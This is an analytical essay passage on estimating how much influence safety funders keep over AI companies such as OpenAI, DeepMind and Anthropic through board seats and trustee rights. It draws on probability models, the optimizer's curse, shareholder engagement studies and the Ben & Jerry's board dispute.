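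A company could weaken the attraction of profit by giving employees more shares if it meets safety goals and avoids accidents. Such awards typically pay out after about three years, but some of the harm from today's research may take much longer to appear. Somebody would also have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from its mission would be a poor choice for that job. Alternatively, the company could pay its staff in cash borrowed on unusual terms. Lawyers have proposed bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon them. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy these.

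The superstakeholder argument would look much weaker if employees with valuable shares supported a board that delayed a lucrative product for safety reasons. It would also look weaker if employees without shares rebelled as often as those with them.

### The people who made the promise leave

A funder can lose influence even when its rights stay the same, because promises often depend on particular people. An executive who breaks a promise to listen to a funder will damage their own reputation. A successor has much less to lose by breaking that promise, and may never have heard of it. For example, DeepMind's second term sheet collapsed after one Google executive left for Apple. The funder's people also change, when their terms end or when they have to resign over a conflict of interest, as Karnofsky did.

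Leadership turnover will probably hurt a funder on average, because funders tend to back a company while its leaders are unusually sympathetic to them, and the typical replacement is likely to be less so. This is regression to the mean, and it would happen even if everyone acted in good faith and the company chose its new leaders without any thought of safety. Turnover can also help a funder, since a new chief executive may care more about safety than the old one.

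Short terms may weaken trustees' influence further. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundation-owned companies keep their purpose better if the foundation's directors are separate from the managers, and that they flourish if those directors think of themselves almost as owners. The chapter gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic's trustees will feel this way. They serve one-year terms, and two of the first five had left without being replaced when the chapter was written. Short terms matter less if the trustees keep re-electing one another.

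A funder can partly protect itself by attaching its rights to an office instead of a person, and by making sure someone it trusts chooses the next holder. Staggered terms also help, because an experienced member can tell a new one what the company promised and why.

DeepMind's history is some evidence that turnover doesn't always destroy influence quickly. The lab kept much of its freedom for more than three years after Page, its main supporter at Alphabet, stepped down. A promise that survived the departure of everyone who had made or received it would be stronger evidence.

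### The influencer stops objecting

A funder's representative may keep their seat, their information and every legal right, but gradually stop using them. People often call this capture, a word they also use for regulators who come to serve the industry they are supposed to supervise.

Personal ties are one cause. It is hard to accuse a friend of recklessness, especially if you will see them at dinner. Someone who visits a company every week also hears its staff's arguments far more often than its critics'. Eden and colleagues describe how foreign companies win acceptance in a country partly by becoming more like its institutions. Similarly, a funder's representative may get a company's leaders to listen by learning to think like them, but may then stop noticing problems that an outsider would see.

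A financial stake also discourages a funder from criticising the company publicly. Suppose a funder's $10 million stake is now worth $1 billion, and a public objection would reduce the share price by 5%. Objecting would cost the funder $50 million, five times what it invested. The funder would be tempted to stay silent even if it planned to give the money away, because $50 million would pay for a lot of safety research. Silence might even be right in a particular case, which makes it harder to notice when the money has begun to distort the funder's judgement.

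Fear of losing access can silence people who have no money at stake. Suppose an objection has a 10% chance of changing a decision and a 30% chance of ending the representative's access to the company. Objecting is then worthwhile only if changing the decision would do more than three times as much good as everything the representative could achieve by keeping access. If they expect the company's technology to become more powerful every year, the most important decisions will always seem to lie ahead. They may therefore never object, and executives who understand this can safely ignore them.

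Some restraint is sensible. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and subordinates may work harder for such a person. A representative can tell restraint from capture by listing in advance the decisions they would oppose and showing the list to someone outside the company who will ask about it later. Holding no shares and having another job to return to also help.

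These cases offer less direct evidence for capture than for the other causes, and some evidence against it. Tallinn criticised Anthropic in public while he was an investor, and Toner criticised OpenAI in print while she was one of its directors. The dispute over her paper shows that the fear of losing access can be reasonable. A director's public silence is much harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether the director has given up objecting or is winning the argument in private.

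## How can expected influence be calculated?

A funder can estimate its influence by listing what has to happen for its support to improve a decision. The company has to grant the right it promised. The funder, or someone it trusts, must still hold that right when an important decision comes up, perhaps years later. If the company's leaders disagree, the funder's side has to win the dispute. Finally, whoever uses the right has to ask for a change that makes things better.

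Most of the causes of shrinking influence affect one of these steps. A staff revolt, for example, makes a dispute harder to win.

### Multiplying the steps

Let *g* be the chance that the company grants the right, *h* the chance that the funder still holds it when needed, *w* the chance that it then wins, and *u* the chance that it uses the win well. The chance that the influence works is

*P* = *g* × *h* × *w* × *u*.

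Each number has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, *w* applies only to a funder that has kept its seat.

As an illustration, suppose a company promises a funder a board seat in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI, and the funder needs it in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The dates are real, but the probabilities are guesses. With a 95% chance that the company grants the seat, a 39% chance that the funder still holds it, a 30% chance of winning and a 60% chance of using the win well,

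*P* = 0.95 × 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.07.

The funder should expect about 7% of the seat's face value, a discount of 93%, although none of the four guesses is especially gloomy.

### How quickly might a funder lose its seat?

The 39% comes from an annual loss rate of 14% over 6.7 years. If the rate *r* stays constant, the chance of still holding the seat after *t* years is exp(−*rt*), which here is exp(−0.14 × 6.7) ≈ 0.39. This formula compounds continuously because the funder could lose the seat on any day. It gives the funder about a 13% chance of losing the seat within a given year and an even chance of still holding it after five years. Reducing the chance of holding the seat by 14% once a year would give 36% instead, but the difference is trivial because the 14% is a guess.

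For comparison, 377 independent directors left the boards of S&P 500 companies in 2026 (Spencer Stuart, 2026), about 7% of the 5,204 in total (*Board Composition*, 2026). At that rate, a funder would have a 63% chance of keeping its seat for 6.7 years. A newly appointed director at a large company probably has a better chance, because the directors who left had served 11.3 years on average, and half were in their seventies.

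A safety funder should expect to do worse, because it may lose its influence along with its representative, whereas shareholders still choose the next director when an S&P 500 director retires. Open Philanthropy seems to have lost control of its seat between three and four and a half years after the grant. One case can't establish a rate of loss, but taken at face value it would suggest between 20% and 35% a year. At 30%, the chance of still holding the seat after 6.7 years falls to 13%.

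A constant rate doesn't work if the right expires on a set date. If Open Philanthropy's right to the seat ended with its three years of payments, then *h* for November 2023 was zero, regardless of how good the relationships were.

### Which guess matters most?

The table changes one guess at a time and leaves the other three as they were.

| Step | Low guess | Resulting *P* | High guess | Resulting *P* |
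|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company grants the seat | 80% | 5.6% | 100% | 7.0% |
| Funder still holds it | 13% (30% annual loss) | 2.3% | 63% (7% annual loss) | 10.7% |
| Funder wins the dispute | 5% | 1.1% | 60% | 13.4% |
| Funder uses the win well | 40% | 4.5% | 80% | 8.9% |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles *P*, so the most important guess is the one that could be wrong by the largest factor. A funder can settle *g* almost completely by reading the contract before it pays. But sensible people could put the chance of winning a serious dispute anywhere from 5% to 60%, so a funder with limited time should spend most of it working out who could defeat its side and how. *P* also depends on when the funder needs the seat, falling from about 13% after two years to about 4% after ten.

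Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) criticises this way of estimating. Its example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave each a 50% chance. Once Trump had passed the first four, this method implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Getting that far showed that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chance at each remaining stage should have gone up. Yudkowsky adds that people forget about other routes to the same result. He also argues that they are reluctant to give any stage a chance as high as 90%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

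A funder could make Silver's mistake too. Suppose half of all arrangements are sturdy, with a 70% chance of keeping the seat for 6.7 years and a 50% chance of winning a dispute, and the other half are fragile, with chances of 8% and 10%. The averages are 39% and 30%, the same as in the example. But nearly all the surviving seats belong to sturdy arrangements, so the chance of winning with a surviving seat is 46%. Using 46% instead of 30% raises *P* from 7% to 10%. A funder that might also get its way by calling the chief executive should estimate that route separately and add whatever it contributes beyond the seat.

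This is a reason to estimate the later steps carefully, but hardly a reason to avoid multiplying. One person who replied to Yudkowsky had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Without it, people tend to be too optimistic about plans with several steps. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes an experiment in which people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on an event with a 50% chance.

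### When is the influence worth its cost?

If *V* is the value of changing the decision and *C* is the total cost of getting the influence, the funder's expected gain is *PV* − *C*. It breaks even when

*P* = *C* / *V*.

*V* should include only the difference the influence makes. Suppose a funder thinks a safer decision would do as much good as $4 billion spent on its next-best grants. If there is a 50% chance that the decision comes up, and a 50% chance that the company would get it wrong without the funder, then *V* is $1 billion.

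*C* has three main parts. The first is the money, which could have gone to other grants. (An investor who expects to get most of it back should count only the shortfall.) The second is the endorsement, which Hoffman thought was what the funder really gave up for the OpenAI seat. He also pointed out that Karnofsky's time was valuable, so a funder should count its representative's time as well. The third is the harm done by speeding up AI. If we count $30 million for the money, the size of the 2017 grant, and use invented figures of $10 million for the endorsement and the representative's time and $20 million for speeding up AI, *C* is $60 million and the break-even probability is 6%.

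At the 7% estimated above (6.7% before rounding), the funder comes out ahead by about $7 million, which is a very thin margin. If the chance of winning is 5% instead of 30%, the funder loses $49 million. The value and two of the costs are made up, so these results don't show whether the 2017 grant was worthwhile.

The funder should multiply the benefit by its 7% chance of getting what it wants but count the costs in full, because it spends the money and gives the endorsement whatever happens. If what it learns about AI research is worth $20 million whether or not it wins, it can subtract this from the $60 million cost, and the break-even probability falls to 4%.

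### Why average influence misleads

A funder that has held a seat for some years might estimate its chance of winning from its own record. Suppose it wins half of its disputes in calm periods, which account for 80% of cases, and 5% of them in serious conflicts, which account for the other 20%. Its average is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41.

The record is accurate, but 41% would be far too high an estimate of the seat's value in preventing a catastrophe. The figure is 5% for decisions that cause a serious conflict, and a decision that could lead to a catastrophe is likely to cause one because it is likely to involve a lot of money or a race with a competitor.

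Statisticians describe this with a covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be low where another is high. Let *I* be the chance of winning a particular dispute, and let *V* now be the value of winning it, which varies from one dispute to the next. Writing E for an average,

E[*IV*] = E[*I*] × E[*V*] + Cov(*I*, *V*).

If winning a calm dispute is worth 1 unit and winning a serious one is worth 100, the average value is 20.8. Multiplying this by the average influence of 0.41 gives about 8.5 units per dispute. But the funder really gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 from the calm disputes and 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 from the serious ones, a total of 1.4. The covariance is the difference, about −7.1, and a funder that ignores it overestimates the value of its seat sixfold. (The calm disputes still supply more than a quarter of the 1.4 units, so they are worth something.)

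Past success is therefore weak evidence unless some of it came when the company had a lot to lose by agreeing. A director who has persuaded the company to hire more safety researchers in five of ten years has learned very little about whether it would cancel a profitable launch. In the earlier example, *w* should be the chance of winning the dispute the funder cares about. If that is 5%, *P* drops to about 1%, and with costs of $60 million the funder needs *V* to be more than $5 billion.

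The covariance could in principle be positive, because executives who have just had a bad accident might listen to a safety expert more closely than before. A funder counting on this should look for an occasion when the company took such advice even though following it was costly.

### The optimizer's curse

Funders often compare several companies and back the one whose offer looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. This happens even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because an option often comes top partly because its value was overestimated.

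The effect grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook example in which all the options are equally good. With three options, the one that looks best will on average look better than it is by about 0.85 of the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of their typical size. With thirty, the gap is about two standard deviations. So if a funder's estimates of its influence are typically off by 10 percentage points, the most promising of three equally good companies will look about 8.5 points better than it is, on average.

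The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others, but Smith and Winkler at first overestimated how much weaker. In a 2007 correction, they reported that a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment look too small. With three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart, the disappointment was 0.54, not 0.22, even though the best-looking option really was the best 73% of the time.

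Backing the company that looks best may still be the right decision, even if its expected payoff is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, makes this point about the curse in general. The choice itself goes wrong when some estimates are much rougher than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's article illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks that box gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box contains. Similarly, a company that is vague about a funder's rights leaves more room to overestimate the funder's influence than one that publishes its bylaws.

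Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected before it looked at this particular deal. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, sets out the formula. The estimate gets a weight of

1 / (1 + (error / spread)²),

where the error is the standard deviation of the estimate's errors and the spread is the standard deviation of the prior. The prior gets the rest of the weight.

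Take a funder whose prior is that promised influence works 5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points. (The next section looks at the evidence for such a figure.) It studies one company closely and estimates a 30% chance, with an error of 10 points. The error is twice the spread, so the estimate gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2, and the corrected chance is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

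The correction can also change which company the funder should back. Suppose a second company offers less, and the funder estimates only a 15% chance, but the terms are clear enough that the error is just 2.5 points. This estimate gets a weight of 0.8, so the corrected chance is 13%, which makes the second company the better choice. In titotal's simulations, half of the charities had errors twice as large as the true differences between charities, the same ratio as for the first company. Picking the highest raw estimate meant choosing one of these speculative charities 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. With the correction, the choice was right about 75% of the time.

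Karnofsky had made a version of this argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), almost six years before he joined OpenAI's board, and Dario Amodei had worked out the mathematics for him. The post also contains a good objection to the rule of thumb. Karnofsky criticised people who multiply an optimistic estimate by an arbitrary figure such as 10% or 20%, because the right adjustment depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is, and how far apart the two are. With the same 5% prior, an estimate of 30% shrinks only to 23% if its error is 3 points, but to about 6% if its error is 30 points. A flat discount therefore best suits funders who have not yet studied the deal or still know very little after studying it.

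The corrected figure is also only approximate, because it depends heavily on the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that the prior follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which here puts about 16% of the probability below zero, even though a chance of success can't be negative. A beta distribution stays between 0 and 1. With the same prior mean and spread, and evidence equivalent to 21 past cases with a 30% success rate, it gives 18% instead of 10%. Funders don't have 21 comparable cases, so 10% is probably closer.

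### Small chances and large stakes

A grant can still be worth making after the funder discounts its chance of changing the decision by 93%, to 7%. If changing the decision is worth $10 billion instead of $1 billion and the costs stay at $60 million, the break-even probability falls from 6% to 0.6%, less than a tenth of the funder's 7% chance. Open Philanthropy could use this reasoning to justify paying a lot for a small chance of a very large impact.

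The costs may not stay at $60 million, however. If the stakes are higher because AI is more dangerous than the funder thought, then speeding it up also does more harm. Let *a* be this harm as a fraction of *V*. With *M* for the money and *E* now standing for the endorsement and the representative's time, the break-even probability becomes

*a* + (*M* + *E*) / *V*.

In the $1 billion example, the harm from speeding up AI was $20 million, so *a* is 2%. If *V* rises to $10 billion, the break-even probability is 2% + 0.4% = 2.4%, and it stays above 2% however large *V* becomes. The money and the endorsement matter less relative to *V* as the stakes rise, but high stakes can't justify a grant that does more harm by speeding up AI than it can be expected to prevent.

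Very large values of *V* are also suspicious in themselves. Karnofsky's 2011 post discusses Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people otherwise. If the claimed harm is large enough, a naive calculation favors paying, however unlikely the threat is. Karnofsky considered a claimed value *X* with an error as large as *X*, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The corrected value is *X* / (*X*² + 1), or about 0.10 when *X* is 10 and 0.01 when *X* is 100. On this model, a claim without good evidence should count for less as it gets larger.

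The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for cases like the mugger's. The choice of prior matters for AI, because one that allows for rare but enormous effects shrinks a large estimate much less. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has reason to use such a prior. But they can still check whether the grant looks worthwhile with *V* at a tenth of their best guess. If it doesn't, the case for the grant depends heavily on *V*, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

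### Counting the same doubt twice

A funder can also be too cautious. After estimating a 7% chance, it might take off another 90% because promised influence usually fails, leaving 0.7%. But the 7% already accounts for losing the seat and losing the dispute, the main ways such promises fail. If the break-even probability is 2.4%, the second discount would make the funder turn down a good grant.

titotal gives an example from charity evaluation. GiveWell multiplies the measured benefits of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment whose results may have been lucky. Adding a correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake, titotal argues, because the 0.13 already allows for that luck.

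Other cases of double counting are harder to spot. A funder might first estimate a 60% chance of success, read about OpenAI and DeepMind, and cut it to 30%. If it then applies the correction above with a 5% prior drawn from the same two companies, it gets 10%, whereas correcting the original 60% would have given 16%. A funder might also reduce *V* because the company would probably ignore its advice, although *w* already covers that.

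The simplest precaution is to write each doubt beside the number it affects. A doubt can appear twice if it lowers two numbers in separate ways. For example, a new chief executive might remove the funder's representative from the board, which lowers *h*, or keep them on the board but stop listening to them, which lowers *w*. The funder should then estimate *w* using only the cases in which its representative is still on the board.

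## How heavy a discount does the evidence support?

A funder who starts from a prior of 5%, as in the last example, needs a reason to choose 5% over 20% or 50%. Open Philanthropy's board seat, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman and DeepMind's bid for independence all disappointed people who had hoped for more control. But these three cases alone can't justify a prior as low as 5%.

### What three failures can prove

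Suppose each case was an independent test with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose also that the funder began with a uniform prior, which treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tests, the expected success rate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no successes in three tests, the estimated success rate is 1/5, or 20%. The probability that the true rate is higher than *x* is (1 − *x*)⁴, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 53%. So the funder can be 95% sure that promised influence works less than about 53% of the time, which is a very weak conclusion.

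The expected rate would fall to 10% after eight failures in a row and to 5% after eighteen. Someone who had seen those eighteen failures would hold almost exactly a prior of 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With so few cases, the starting assumption also matters a lot. Another standard prior, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 or 100%, gives 12.5% after three failures instead of 20%.

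The cases aren't independent either. Two of them happened at OpenAI, under the same nonprofit board. Counting OpenAI once leaves two failures, which raises the expected rate to 25% and the upper bound to 63%. DeepMind's case is also linked to OpenAI's, since ChatGPT's success led Google to take closer control of DeepMind. If the growing commercial value of AI explains all three failures, the evidence is closer to a single observation, which gives an expected rate of 33% and an upper bound of 78%. These higher rates shouldn't reassure the funder much, because the next company it backs will probably face the same commercial pressure.

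Nobody chose the cases at random, either. Journalists write books about boardroom battles, but seldom about a director who privately talks a chief executive out of a bad idea. If half of all such arrangements worked, but a failure were nine times as likely as a success to become famous, nine out of ten famous cases would be failures. Three famous cases would then all be failures 73% of the time. If only 5% of arrangements worked, the figure would be 98%. Three famous failures would therefore raise the odds of the lower success rate by a factor of only about 1.3.

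The ninefold difference is invented. Some failures also stay hidden, because a funder that quietly loses its influence has little reason to announce it. Choosing cases because the companies became important is less of a problem, since a safety funder mostly cares about its influence over important companies.

It is also unclear what should count as a failure. DeepMind never became independent, but it kept much of its freedom for about nine years. OpenAI's directors had to take Altman back, but they won an outside review and kept him off the board until the following March. If both count as successes, the record is two successes in three cases, and the formula gives an expected success rate of 60%.

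Critics and defenders can each choose the definition that suits them once they know how a case ended. To prevent this, before it pays, a funder should write down what it wants the company to change, by when, and for how long the change must last, as well as what it expects the company to do without its money. Open Philanthropy published some good questions in 2017, but it did not say what answer would count as a failure.

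### What shareholders get when they ask

Researchers have much larger samples of shareholders privately asking companies to change, which investors call engagement. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015) summarises a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of one large asset manager's requests to 613 American public companies between 1999 and 2009. The study covers 2,152 sequences of letters, calls and meetings, each about a single issue. The manager succeeded in 18% of them, usually after two or three contacts, and the median success took a year.

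A sequence counted as a success if the manager recorded a "milestone", an improvement in how the company behaved on that issue. An earlier draft, Dimson, Karakaş and Li's *Active Ownership* (2012), gives an example. In March 2005 the manager asked a company whether it planned to publish a report on its social responsibility. The company published an interim report fourteen months later, after a letter, a voicemail, a formal shareholder proposal and help from several other investors.

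Requests about corporate governance, such as directors' pay or shareholders' rights, succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 13% for environmental, social and ethical requests. In the draft's breakdown, the rate was about 18% for environmental management and 17% for labour standards, but below 10% for human rights and public health. The draft suggests that managers resist changes that cost the company money and mainly benefit other people.

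But cost can't be the whole explanation. A report is usually cheap, yet only three of 62 requests about sustainability disclosure succeeded. The draft also puts many of the successes into "other" categories, so it is hard to tell which requests worked. Companies were more likely to agree if they worried about their reputation and could afford the change, and if the same manager had persuaded them before.

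The 18% comes from more than two thousand sequences, so its margin of error would be only about two percentage points if the sequences were independent. It is much less certain that the 18% measures influence, because the manager kept its own record of successes and some companies might have changed anyway. For example, one technology firm announced new environmental commitments three months after the manager signed a joint letter to it, but Greenpeace had also been campaigning on the issue. However, the data stop in mid-2009, when some requests were still under discussion, so the final success rate may have been higher.

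Investors' requests succeed much more often when they work together. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2026) studied joint requests organised by the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network that the United Nations helped found. Of the 1,077 requests with a recorded outcome, 52.7% succeeded. The paper also reports that in the 2015 study, environmental and social requests succeeded 45.2% of the time when the manager worked with others and 2.8% of the time when it acted alone.

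Some of that enormous difference may exist because investors work together on requests that companies are already inclined to grant. Success was also easy in many of the later projects, where a company only had to improve its score on a scorecard. Success rates for individual projects ranged from 0% to 100%. Dimson and colleagues attribute the 100%, for a project on corporate lobbying about climate change, to worldwide support for limiting warming. They have fairly good evidence that leadership helps, because the network's staff, not the investors, decided which projects would have a lead investor. Projects with a lead investor had a success rate 23% to 31% higher after the researchers allowed for differences between the companies and investors.

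Like a safety funder, the asset manager had very few votes, owning on average 0.1% of each company, and it asked for changes that would partly benefit outsiders. But a funder with a board seat has much better access than a shareholder who writes letters, and a young company may want more money from the funder. For requests that are easy to grant, a funder might expect to do better than 18%.

The study is weaker evidence about costly requests, because the companies in it were mostly large and mature, and few of the requests threatened their main business. Asking one of them for a sustainability report is very different from asking an AI company to let a competitor release its model first. Activist pension funds and hedge funds, which push harder, had success rates of 41% to 60% in studies cited in the 2012 draft. But hedge funds usually want changes that they expect to raise the share price,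 while a safety funder may want a change that lowers it.

### Ben & Jerry's and the promise that lasted twenty years

These studies follow a request for a year or two, but a safety funder may need its influence to last a decade or more. The best-known example of a promise tested over that long is from the sale of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its political activism. In April 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever (2000) announced that it would buy Ben & Jerry's for $326 million. The deal let Ben & Jerry's keep an independent board to protect its social mission.

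Ben & Jerry's terms with Unilever were far stronger than anything Open Philanthropy got from OpenAI. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief for the foundation and the independent directors, Unilever could appoint only one director. The independent directors held a majority and chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if most of the others asked it to in writing. They could also overrule the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and the use of the trademark. The brief quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

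According to the brief, the board stopped the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients, and banned genetically modified ones. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, but co-founder Jerry Greenfield also said that the company had spoken out freely for more than twenty years under Unilever. He had little reason to flatter Unilever, since he wrote this in a letter complaining that the company's independence was gone (Fortune, 2025). If the brief is right about the factory and the ingredients, the board won some disputes that cost Unilever money.

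In May 2021, the board decided to stop selling ice cream in the West Bank. According to Ben & Jerry's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), Unilever at first said publicly that it had always recognised the board's right to make such decisions. The next year it sold the brand's rights there without the board's consent. The directors sued, and in December 2022 Unilever settled by promising again to respect their authority.

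The second promise lasted less than two years. In 2024 the directors sued again, and later accused Unilever of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza or criticised Donald Trump, and of forcing out a chief executive who had cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a separate company called Magnum, and the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her position the same month. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has accused Mittal of abusive conduct and creating a toxic culture. Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they smeared her for supporting Palestinian rights.

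On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He accepted that the merger agreement gave the board authority over parts of the business, but ruled that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The ruling was largely about who could sue, so it did not settle whether Unilever had censored the company. The directors can still sue over new rules about who may serve on the board and over some missed payments (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*).

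Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Ben Cohen, the other co-founder, told Wells-Spackman (2026) that the company had added the directors improperly (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The foundation now says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls this a mischaracterisation. In July it said it was firmly committed to funding the foundation (Harvey 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

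Ben & Jerry's social mission has not disappeared. Brady (2026) notes in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that the chief executive, Jochanan Senf, still comments publicly on democracy and the American midterm elections, and sales have grown by 9% this year. But Senf told Brady that "the management team is running the business". The people Unilever promised to leave in charge of the social mission would probably say that this was not the arrangement.

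The board's independence lasted about 22 years if we count the 2022 sale as its end. One loss in 22 years suggests an annual loss rate of about 5%, roughly a third of the 14% guessed for a funder's seat. At 5%, a funder would have about a 70% chance of still holding its seat after 6.7 years, compared with 39% at the 14% rate. A single case can't establish that rate, but it is a reason to doubt that every promise of independence decays as quickly as Open Philanthropy's did.

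Ben & Jerry's had some advantages that an AI company's safety funder lacks. It negotiated before the sale, when Unilever wanted its bid to stand out. Its activism was also part of the brand, so for many years Unilever could profit from leaving the board alone. And Unilever's future never depended on controlling Ben & Jerry's, whereas Google came to see DeepMind's work as central to its business. But the board faced a tougher opponent than most funders do in one way, because Unilever owned the whole company, while an AI company's investors may disagree among themselves.

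The board's success also depended on what it asked for. It apparently did well on factories and ingredients, but lost when it took a position that embarrassed its owner in an international dispute. A funder who had looked only at the board's first twenty years would have greatly overestimated its chances of prevailing over the West Bank.

### The case for a lighter discount

People who think a 90% discount is too heavy can point out that influence often leaves no public trace. An executive may drop a plan because one director is sure to object, without the board ever discussing it. The engagement research offers some support for their point. The 2012 draft describes three successful requests in detail, and a search of news archives found that newspapers had not covered the issues in two of them at the time.

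Hearing nothing about a funder's influence is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, although how weak depends on what the funder was trying to change. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a director got a company to make a minor change and, if so, a 90% chance that nobody would have reported it. Hearing nothing should lower our estimate only to 47%. Now suppose the change was to cancel a profitable product. Customers, investors and staff would notice, so there might be only a 10% chance that it would stay secret. Hearing nothing should then lower our estimate from 50% to 9%.

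This is a good reason to use a lighter discount for modest requests, but only a weak one for demanding requests. Hidden successes may well be common, but most are probably small, because small changes are the easiest to hide. Even for small changes, a funder can't assume that successes it has never heard of exist, because then no record of failure could change its mind. The funder can ask its own representative for examples in confidence, and should be worried if the answer is vague.

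Defenders of board seats also cite the information and contacts a funder gains, but the discount doesn't apply to these. The funder should still ask whether it could have got them more cheaply. Some of what a director learns is confidential, so the director may not be able to share it with the funder's staff.

The famous cases involved unusually ambitious demands, and most funders will never try anything as hard. Applying a single discount to every kind of influence is therefore a mistake. But a funder who backs an AI company for fear of a catastrophe can't rely on modest requests alone, since preventing one might require the company to give up something it badly wants.

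### A range for each kind of request

The ranges below are judgements, and a sensible person could halve or double most of the figures. They cover every step from the company's promise to a better decision, for a request that comes up within about five years of the payment. They already include the chance that the funder loses its seat, so a funder that uses them should not discount for it again.

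| What the funder wants | Chance that the influence works | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap change, such as publishing a safety policy or sharing test results | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| A change with a moderate cost, such as delaying a launch by a month | 5–20% | 80–95% |
| A transfer of control, such as accepting an independent board | 2–10% | 90–98% |
| Halting a profitable product | 1–5% | 95–99% |

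The range for cheap changes is based mostly on the engagement studies. It starts slightly above the asset manager's 18% because a funder with a seat has better access, and ends below the success rates for joint requests because some of those companies would have changed anyway. The range for moderately costly changes is a compromise between that evidence and the reasons to expect resistance, and is probably the least reliable of the four.

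For transfers of control, the DeepMind talks and the OpenAI dismissal point to a low figure. The main reason not to go lower is the Ben & Jerry's case, because a company that wants a deal badly enough will sometimes sign strong terms, which can last for decades. A funder that already has such terms in a signed contract should use a higher figure.

The last range has the least direct evidence. None of these cases includes a small funder stopping a profitable AI product, but very few may have tried. AI companies do sometimes accept costly delays. According to Brady, Anthropic said at the end of November 2026 that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safeguards. Nothing in that announcement suggests a funder was responsible.

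The 5% prior is therefore reasonable for requests that would cost the company a lot, and too pessimistic for requests that would cost it little. Someone whose 5% is equivalent to having seen eighteen straight failures should raise it to about 9.5% after one clear success, such as a well-documented case of a funder halting a profitable product.

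## Do the present arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI deserve a smaller discount?

Both companies in late 2026 differ considerably from the OpenAI that Open Philanthropy joined in 2017. Trustees without a financial stake can elect most of Anthropic's directors, and a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop the company from releasing a model. Either power would justify a smaller discount if it held up in a serious dispute. To judge that, a funder needs to know who holds the power, how they could lose it, who could resist them, and whether they have ever used it in a way that hurt the company. The power's origin also matters, because a funder can't count a safeguard as a return on its money if the founders designed it or a government required it.

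### What Anthropic's early funders kept

Tallinn and Moskovitz backed Anthropic from its first funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom Tallinn had proposed for the board, served until 2024. The terms of his service do not seem to be public, but no right to name his successor remained after he left. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), lists who could fill each of the seven seats that October: holders of common stock elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust four. Open Philanthropy's seat on Anthropic's board thus lasted about three years at most, no longer than its hold on the OpenAI seat.

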